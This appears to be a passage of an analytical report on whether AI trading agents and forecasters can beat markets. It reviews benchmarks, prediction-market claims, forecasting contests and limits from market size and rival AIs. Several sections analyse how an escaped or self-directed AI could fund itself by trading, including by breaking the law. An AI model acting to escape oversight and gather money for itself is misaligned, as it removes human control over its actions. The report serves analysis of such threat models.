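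The disguise changed how the models reasoned. When one model could see the real codes, it justified purchases by calling companies defensive or leaders in their industry, although its data included nothing about their businesses. With the codes hidden, it wrote only about price moves. To check that the disguise worked, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify shares from the disguised data. The best model's first guess was right only 3% of the time.

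Zhu and colleagues then divided each return into three parts. The first came from the general rise in Chinese shares. The second came from style, meaning a preference for a class of shares, such as those that had recently risen. The third came from choosing individual shares, and is the closest of the three to alpha.

| Model | Median return | Market and style | Share selection |
|---|---|---|---|
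| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +71.0% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +51.8% | −14.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +58.0% | −4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +51.6% | +0.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +56.0% | −7.4% |
| *Share index* | *+36.9%* | | |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | +47.0% | −13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +61.9% | −38.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +1.4% | +61.6% | −43.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | +67.0% | −61.9% |
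| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | +54.1% | −77.8% |

The last two columns are averages over several runs, so they don't add up to the median in the first column. GPT-5.5's average return was 36.9%, far below its median, which shows how much one model's results can vary between runs.

Half the models beat the index, but only Claude gained anything from choosing shares, and its gain of 0.2% over more than two years is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the models' gains came from the general rise in Chinese shares. A smaller amount came from their style, which was usually to buy volatile shares that had recently moved a lot. Ranking the models by returns would therefore have made half of them look more skilled than they were. The four worst models traded at least 73 times the value of their accounts each year, while the five best traded no more than 44 times.

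Picking a profitable style may be a skill, but all ten models gained from style, including those that lost money overall, so it looks more like a shared habit than a judgement about the market. The best of eighteen conventional forecasting programs returned 86.6%, about the same as Qwen, but never fell more than 7.4% from its peak, while Qwen at one point fell 24.5%.

A test with prices alone also leaves out reading, which language models do best. Wang gave six small and mid-sized models both news and American share prices from 2020, 2022 and 2026, in 91 runs, showing each headline only after its publication. None of the runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The agents preferred companies with good news, but they did no worse when Wang removed the headlines or swapped them with other companies' headlines.

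During the 2020 crash, the agents cut the proportion of their money held in shares from 69% at the market's peak to 14% at its lowest point. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had raised it to only 42%. An AI without emotions can therefore still sell at the worst time, much as people do when they panic.

With a year of data, an alpha would have to be about 14 percentage points to stand out clearly from luck, so a single run in Wang's test could miss even a large one. The average over all the runs is better evidence. Neither Wang nor Zhu and colleagues tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the results may understate what AI can do.

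*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. But the account was running on fixed backup rules instead of the language models' judgements, and its worst fall was bigger than the fund's.

### From $35 to $2 million

The best evidence that AI can make easy money comes from prediction markets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes meeting the founder of Preseen, a forecasting company, at a conference. The founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That is a 57,000-fold gain, or about 5% a day, more than twice the 2% a day that seemed implausible earlier. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio.

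The only evidence for both claims is the companies' word, though Alexander believed them. The companies sell forecasts, or plan to, so they benefit from such stories. People are unlikely to mention at a conference that their AI lost their $35. According to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*, more than half of Polymarket's accounts lost money on the November 2026 elections.

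Luck is nevertheless a poor explanation for the $2 million, if the story is true and nobody added money along the way. In a series of fair bets, the chance of multiplying a stake by 57,000 is at most one in 57,000, and there are probably only a few hundred serious AI forecasters, so it is unlikely that any of them would do it by luck. Luck could much more easily explain the 25% return. If a portfolio's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 25%, about one portfolio in six will do that well in a given year by luck. FutureSearch also claimed similar success on Kalshi and Polymarket, which would make luck less likely.

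Alexander asked Preseen's founder whether he could do it again in the next seven months, which would have brought in more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had taken it, and people with similar AIs were now competing for the rest. By Alexander's account, a good human forecaster might spend hours finding one mispriced contract and then bet only a few thousand dollars on it before the price corrected. An AI can do this for hundreds of contracts a week. The AI's advantage was cheap labour in small markets, and the limited amount it could bet in them stopped the account's growth long before it was large by hedge fund standards.

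Two million dollars would still pay for a lot of rented servers. An AI trading for itself would have become rich by most people's standards, without knowing much about finance, if it had been able to open an account and had found these markets before its competitors.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a smaller test with a published trading record. Researchers gave $200 to Gemini 3 to bet on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. The account gained 80%, or about $160, from 236 orders. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%, so most of the profit came from a few bets. In the same researchers' simulations on past events, most models lost money.

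*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) simulated bets on American economic growth in the first quarter of 2026, at Polymarket's prices. All four AI agents made a profit. Bets based on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's free forecast did too, which suggests that these prices were easy to beat. All the bets depended on the same growth figure, so the agents' four profits are closer to one success than to four separate ones.

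### How AI forecasters rank against people

Forecasting contests avoid some of these problems because they also publish the losers' scores. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of AI systems with a team of ten professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores since 2024. Zero would mean a tie, and negative numbers mean the humans did better.

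| Period | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The humans' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to rule out luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, but humans held six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

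Results from the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to everyone, are similar. In spring 2026, humans came first and second, and Preseen's AI system came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August an AI called laertes was leading the summer contest, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, whose system had fallen to around 40th by July. That fall suggests that luck plays a large part in a contest of about fifty questions, which is a reason not to treat one good season as proof of skill. Preseen's system had also beaten every human in a Metaculus contest about financial markets.

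By November, Alexander had written in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Wilson's results are better evidence that they equalled the best humans than that they beat them.

Matching the best human forecasters isn't enough to make money, however, because a trader's forecasts have to be more accurate than the market price by enough to cover trading costs. The price may be far off in a quiet market with a few amateurs, but the price of a large company's shares already reflects the work of many professionals, some of whom use the same AI.

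### What a prompt leaves out

The systems that did well had more than a prompt. A forecasting company usually builds a program, often called a scaffold or harness, around an ordinary model such as ChatGPT or Claude. The program breaks the research into steps and assigns them to copies of the model. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system one question, it consulted 212 sources in five minutes and charged $8. Metaculus once estimated that such programs improve forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. In November 2026 Alexander put the gap at six months, and expected ordinary models to match the best humans by the end of the year.

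Both kinds of system traded on Kalshi, which allows a rough comparison. The six models in Prediction Arena, which had web search and could make notes, chose their own bets and lost an average of 22.6%. In the $200 test, Gemini mainly estimated probabilities. A formula turned these into bets, and a filter removed contracts with ambiguous rules or of a type that language models forecast badly. The models, markets and dates differed, so the formula and filter may not explain the whole gap. But they addressed the most common faults in the arenas, which were bad bet sizes and trades made for no good reason.

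Zhang and colleagues found no link between how much the models searched and how well they did, so better research tools won't necessarily help. Research can also cost more than it earns. At $8 a forecast, a $100 bet with a 5% edge has an expected gain of $5, which leaves a loss of $3. A company running its own system presumably pays less per forecast than its customers do.

These differences suggest that the arenas underestimate what AI could earn with proper preparation. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that an agent from one of the arenas should do better inside a top hedge fund, where it would have private research and better access to markets. Moran compared eleven arenas and found that at least one model made money in each, but the median model was profitable in only two.

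Like the hedge-fund databases, the public record of AI trading may be missing both the worst failures and the best results. Alexander Izydorczyk, who used to lead data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that none of the AI trading bots he follows had shown a lasting edge. He added that if one did start to work, its owner would keep quiet about it.

### Who lets AI trade in late 2026

Large financial firms use language models for almost everything, but don't let them choose trades on their own. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that the models read news for quant funds, draft memos for hedge funds and look for fraud at banks, while people remain responsible for trading real money. Sina reports that at Chinese brokers and fund managers, language models gather information and write reports, while people and older statistical systems choose the trades. The hedge funds that gained 2 to 4 percentage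 points a year from generative AI probably used it this way, to supplement their existing data and staff.

One exception is a firm called Intelligent Alpha, which runs a fund on language models' decisions. It also publishes a test in which ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. This figure doesn't measure profit, because a correct prediction earns nothing if other investors expected the same result.

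Private investors have fewer safeguards and more freedom. Besides Robinhood's agents, they can use agents on the investing app Public, which has begun letting customers' agents trade Kalshi's contracts or use the contracts' prices as signals for other investments, according to *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Nof1 plans to sell a system for building trading agents after a second season of Alpha Arena, which had not started by late November 2026. Azhang has said that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need a sophisticated program around them. He has a commercial interest in that claim, since his company would sell the program, but the results of his contests support it.

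These agents are better at following rules than at finding profitable trades. When Wang told one to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or falling markets, it reduced its shareholdings by 30 percentage points on average and suffered smaller losses in downturns. An investor with a good strategy could therefore use an agent to carry it out, but few investors seem to have one. Users of Barton and colleagues' second platform chose their agents' settings and could write their own strategies, but none was in profit on 12 July 2026.

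## Whether greater intelligence would make trading easy money

Poor results from today's trading agents don't settle what a more capable AI could do. The argument that such an AI could easily get rich by trading needs five claims to be true:

1. Market prices contain errors.
2. A capable enough AI could find them in advance.
3. It could trade on them before others did.
4. The profit would be large enough to matter.
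5. The AI would need little specialised knowledge of markets.

The record of the 97 published patterns and the slow reaction of prices to news are good evidence that prices contain errors. The other four claims don't follow from that, because some errors can't be detected in advance and others are smaller than the cost of trading on them.

### A market that people can't beat may still be beatable

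Most professional funds trail an index, but this shows only that markets are hard for people to beat. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, calls a forecaster efficient relative to you if you can't predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligence wouldn't know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you would have no reason to expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because it could make any correction you could think of.

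According to Yudkowsky, the market often misjudges companies in the S&P 500, but nobody can reliably predict which of their share prices will rise or fall by 10% over the next month. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example from chess. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, makes moves that lose to the program Stockfish, but an ordinary player can't tell which moves those are. Carlsen is efficient relative to the ordinary player but not relative to Stockfish. In the same way, a market could be efficient relative to every human trader and still make mistakes that an AI could see.

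This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the record of human funds proves markets are unbeatable. But unlike a chess position, which both players can see in full, a share's price may depend on facts that no public source contains. Relative efficiency also doesn't rank a trader above or below the market, because a trader can see some of the market's errors while making errors that other traders can see, such as the trading agents' preference for whichever assets were listed on their screen.

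An AI therefore doesn't have to understand everything better than the market does. If it understood only shipping companies better, it could trade only their shares. But it has to know where its advantage lies. Good forecasters can all make the same mistake. Alexander notes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Anyone who recognized that they were underestimating AI progress had an advantage over them on that subject, regardless of general ability.

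AI forecasters have also been weaker at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. According to Alexander, they did significantly worse on these in a test in about late 2025, and experts think they are still behind the best human forecasters. Traders need such forecasts all the time. For example, a trader who predicts that a company's profits will rise also has to judge how its share price will react if they do.

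### What a price chart can't show

Some writers on AI risk treat it as obvious that a superintelligence could have earned far more than 20% a year between 2010 and 2020 by trading the shares of one large company. They think it could probably have done so even if all its information had been a year old. A fair return for such a company would be below 20%, so they conclude that the shares were badly mispriced.

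Suppose the share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%. A trader who knew each day's move in advance, and went long or short accordingly, would make an average of 1.6% a day and multiply the account about fifty-fold in a year. Much less foresight would still pay. A trader who got the direction right on 53% of days would earn about 20% a year before costs, and one who got it right on 59% of days would double the account every year. (This assumes that the trader is no better at predicting big moves than small ones.)

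The claim is therefore roughly that an AI could have been right on well over 53% of days. Medallion was right on only 50.75% of its trades. Those trades were different, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a few percentage points of accuracy are a lot to assume.

We can't tell from a price chart whether anyone could have reached that accuracy. Suppose a drug company's shares will be worth $20 if a clinical trial succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the chance of success is 50%. The right price on the evening before the announcement is $10. If the trial succeeds, the price doubles and $10 looks like a huge mistake on the chart, but it was a mistake only if something known at the time showed that the chance was higher than 50%.

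Some pricing errors were visible at the time. The S&P 500 reached a record on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China locked down Wuhan to contain the new coronavirus. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* mentions that friends of its authors made good money by predicting how lockdowns would affect share prices.

On 10 February, one private investor put about a tenth of a portfolio into options that would pay out if the index fell. The options first lost about 40% of their value, then peaked at 30 to 50 times their purchase price. The investor sold some of them along the way and ended up with about ten times the stake. So an outsider could spot a large error in the world's most closely watched market, but the result still depended heavily on when the investor sold.

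Such a success is memorable, but the failures are hard to count because few people write about them. People who bought similar options during earlier disease scares presumably lost their money. A fairer test gives an AI only the information known on each date and counts every decision. Wang's test of news and American share prices did this and found no alpha, although it used small and mid-sized models.

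### How much of the future anyone can predict

Even a perfect reasoner can't predict everything. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that there are few real-world tasks at which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They thought that chance makes much of the error in forecasting unavoidable, and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

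If AI clearly and repeatedly beat such a team on geopolitical questions, that would refute the prediction about forecasting. According to Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, two more years should be enough to settle this. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right if AI stops improving once it matches the best people, and they are wrong if it keeps improving far beyond them.

So far AI has roughly matched the best human forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. But luck plays a large part in the cup, and the AI was not competing against an organised team. Metaculus's comparison of AI with a team of ten professionals was still effectively a tie that summer.

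According to de Neufville, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled people on its test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the questions are on topics such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. A forecaster can answer those largely from databases, so doing well on them doesn't show much skill at judging new political situations. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable.

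The evidence against the prediction about persuasion is stronger. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people in almost 19,000 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Giving to charity isn't clearly against a person's interests, so the result doesn't strictly refute the prediction, but it makes it harder to believe that people are near the limit of persuasiveness in general.

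The AI's advantage seems to have come from producing more information more quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. Preseen's profits on Kalshi also came mainly from doing more work in less time.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, calls its predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have withdrawn them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that their main thesis is about how technology affects society, not about any specific impact, and that parts of it may eventually need revising. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on easily checked tasks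 and on open-ended ones. Trading doesn't fit neatly into either group, because anyone can check an account balance but it can take years to find out whether the trader has any skill.

Whether people are close to the limit of what can be predicted matters less for trading than it seems. A trader who correctly predicts the direction of a share on 53% of days explains less than 1% of the variation in its returns. Even if the rest were pure chance, the trader would still earn about 20% a year before costs.

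Prediction markets are similar. Suppose a market of skilled people puts the chance of an event at 50%, and the event is going to happen. Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* estimates that the best possible AI would put the chance at 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the assumptions. These assumptions are guesses. The 62% figure, for example, assumes that the best human forecasters are as far from perfect as the best human chess players.

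Even the lowest figure would be worth a lot of money. Suppose an AI looks at many contracts priced at 50 cents and correctly puts the chance at 64% for half of them and 36% for the others. Some of the events it thought unlikely will happen anyway, so its average forecast for the events that happen is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. But it can pay 50 cents for a contract worth 64 cents, an expected profit of 28% before fees.

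This doesn't show that an AI could do as well with shares. Daniel Reeves, who thinks people may be close to the limit, co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for film revenues. Alexander thinks it about 70% likely that AI will go far beyond the best people, and replies that sports leagues try to keep results uncertain, for example by capping salaries so that teams are evenly matched. But share prices resemble evenly matched teams, because traders buy and sell until a bet in either direction looks about equally good, which removes most of what was easy to predict.

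### Two per cent a day

Commenters disagreed about how much money an AI could make from any errors it found. One replied to the commenter who suggested 2% a day that trading uses up each opportunity, as it did with company C's shares. Others answered that the AI could then look for another underpriced share, and could run more copies of itself to search faster. Two hedge funds with ten employees each can make twice as much as one, even though their employees are no cleverer.

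Running more copies of an AI helps while many pricing errors remain undiscovered, but once the copies have found most of them, the AI has to wait for new ones to appear. Preseen's AI reached that point on Kalshi with $2 million.

The stock market is much larger, and the square-root law gives a rough idea of when its size would limit an AI. Suppose an AI with $10,000 can identify shares that will rise or fall by 3% the next day, and each share has a daily volume of $100 million and a daily standard deviation of 2%. The AI could put $25 million into one of them before the cost of its own trading reached 1%, leaving it a 2% gain.

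| Time | Account at 2% a day | Shares it must find each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.5 million | 1 |
| 2 years | $216 million | 9 |
| 3 years | $32 billion | About 1,270 |

If returns follow a bell curve, only about 130 out of a thousand such shares move by 3% or more on a given day. An AI that knew all these moves in advance, and never put more than $25 million into one share, would run out of large moves to trade on after about two and a half years, when it had a little over $3 billion. Greater intelligence wouldn't raise this limit, because it comes from the number of large moves.

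A less capable AI that found one such share a day would stop compounding at $25 million, after about 19 months, and would then make $500,000 a day. The size of the market is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could make trillions by trading shares, but not that it could make millions. The hard part of making millions is predicting even one 3% move a day. A trader who knew the next day's price of just one share would average only 1.6% a day, so the AI would have to choose among many shares and be right about nearly all its choices.

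Trading on better information also drives away the people who lose money because of it. In the dealer example, 20 informed traders together won 2 from each of 80 uninformed ones. If AI copies raise the number of informed traders to 80, the dealer widens the spread, each uninformed trader loses 5, and the informed traders' combined profit rises from 160 to 400. With 320 informed traders it rises to 640, so sixteen times as many informed traders make only four times as much in total. By then each uninformed trader loses 8 on an asset worth about 100. Anyone who doesn't urgently need to trade will stop, and if all the uninformed traders leave, the informed ones make nothing.

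Small markets have fewer experts, but the gap between buying and selling prices can be wide. Suppose the most anyone will pay for a contract is 20 cents and the least anyone will sell it for is 80 cents. An AI that correctly thinks the contract is worth 40 cents can't make money at either price. It can offer to buy at 30 cents and sell at 50 cents, but then it has to wait for someone to accept, and its profit has to cover the fees and the interest it loses while its money is tied up.

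### When the rivals are also AIs

A trader's profit depends on how much better its forecast is than the price, which depends on the best rivals willing to trade. Suppose people think a contract is worth 50 cents and an AI correctly thinks it is worth 64. If no other AI is trading, the first AI can make up to 14 cents per contract. If a rival AI values the contract at 63 cents and has already bought enough to raise the price to that level, only one cent is left, even though the first AI's forecast is still much better than people's.

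The effect is even greater for large share trades, because the maximum profit rises with the cube of the edge. If an AI's edge over its best rival is a tenth of its edge over people, its maximum profit is a thousandth of what it would be against people alone.

Many rivals may be copies of the same model. An AI that escaped from a company selling access to it would have to trade against customers using that same model. The copies wouldn't all make the same trades, since their instructions and data differ, but the escaped one couldn't count on being the only one to notice a pricing error. The information costs in Grossman and Stiglitz's model mean that some pricing errors would remain, but not that this AI would profit from them.

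An AI that was ahead of every model on the market would be in a better position. If it could make 2% a day, a six-month lead would multiply its money by about 12, turning $10,000 into $121,000 or $1 million into $12 million. Its profit would therefore depend heavily on how long the lead lasted and how much money it started with.

An AI company could also use its unreleased models to trade, so even the best model might have a rival. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* mentions a reviewer's suspicion that AI companies already consult such models about their own strategy. But large financial firms don't let language models choose trades on their own, and an AI acting for itself could start trading before those firms had finished testing a similar model. This head start might last for months, though it wouldn't help the AI compete on speed with high-speed traders.

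Dan Gardner, who writes about forecasting, says in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* that someone whose forecasts are consistently a few per cent better than the vast majority's can make billions in stock markets. This may be true of a person or firm with few equals. But once thousands of traders can rent the same forecaster, its forecasts are close to the market price, and forecasting better than most people is no longer enough to make that kind of money.

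### Whether intelligence can replace specialised knowledge

A language model has been trained on more finance textbooks than any trader has read, so it wouldn't be ignorant in the way a beginner is. But it would lack unpublished information, such as private data, records of how a firm's own orders moved prices, and other traders' positions.

Careful reasoning can replace some private data. In the drug trial example, an AI that understood the underlying biology better than the market might put the chance of success at 60% instead of 50%. It would then value the shares at $12 instead of $10, an expected return of 20%, without having seen any patient's results. Someone who had seen the results would know whether the shares were worth $20 or nothing, and could make far more. The AI would also lose its whole stake 40% of the time, so it would need to bet on many such trials, and only a limited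 number take place each year.

In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Mark Xu compares a runaway AI to a hedge fund's former employee, who could trade on the fund's secret strategies or sell them to other funds. Reasoning can't easily replace that kind of knowledge. Xu uses the comparison to argue that the AI's most valuable possession is its own trained model, since a rival would have to spend a great deal to develop another. This is a reason to expect such an AI to be powerful, but not to expect it to trade well. An AI trained inside a hedge fund might know the fund's strategies, while one trained for general use would probably have to discover its own.

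Secret strategies may also be worth less to the employee than they seem, because the old fund is still using them. Suppose the fund in the earlier example, whose 5% advantage shrank by one percentage point for every $1 billion invested, has grown to $4 billion. An employee then leaves, starts a $100 million fund and copies the old fund's trades. The strategy now has $4.1 billion invested in it, so the employee beats the benchmark by only 0.9%. If the new fund were the only one using the strategy, it could beat the benchmark by 4.9%.

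An AI willing to break the law might have advantages that honest traders lack, so the returns of lawful funds may understate what it could earn.

A lawful alternative is to learn by making small trades. Suppose an AI wants to measure how much its own $10,000 orders move the price of a share with a daily volume of $100 million. By the square-root law, each order moves the price by about 0.02%, but the price also moves by about 0.1% in a typical minute for other reasons. The AI would need about 100 orders to detect the effect. If it bought and sold 50 times, at a cost of 0.1% each time, it would spend about $500, or 5% of a $10,000 account. That is little compared with the years Renaissance spent learning to predict its trading costs, although Renaissance needed to know them for thousands of shares and much larger orders.

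Small trades can also reveal faults in the AI's software. A test order sent through each of Knight Capital's eight servers, with a hard limit on how much it could buy, would have shown that one server kept sending orders when it should have stopped.

The AI can test for a large edge in the same way. The edge of 0.5% a day in the earlier examples takes only about three months of daily trades to confirm. An edge of 0.05% takes about 6,400 trades, and rivals may find the same pattern before the AI has made them all. Trading costs also matter more with the smaller edge, because a round-trip cost of 0.1% is twice its size.

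An AI can learn very little about large trades from making small ones. Other traders may change their prices or copy the trade when they see a $10 million order, but a $10,000 order doesn't alert them. The AI has to increase its order size gradually and measure the cost at each step, and an AI in a hurry may not want to take the time.

Small trades also don't show what happens when many funds have to sell at once. An AI that had made thousands of small, profitable trades in quant funds' favourite shares in 2006 would have learned accurately what those trades cost that year. That knowledge would have made it more confident but no safer in August 2007, when many quant funds sold those shares at the same time.
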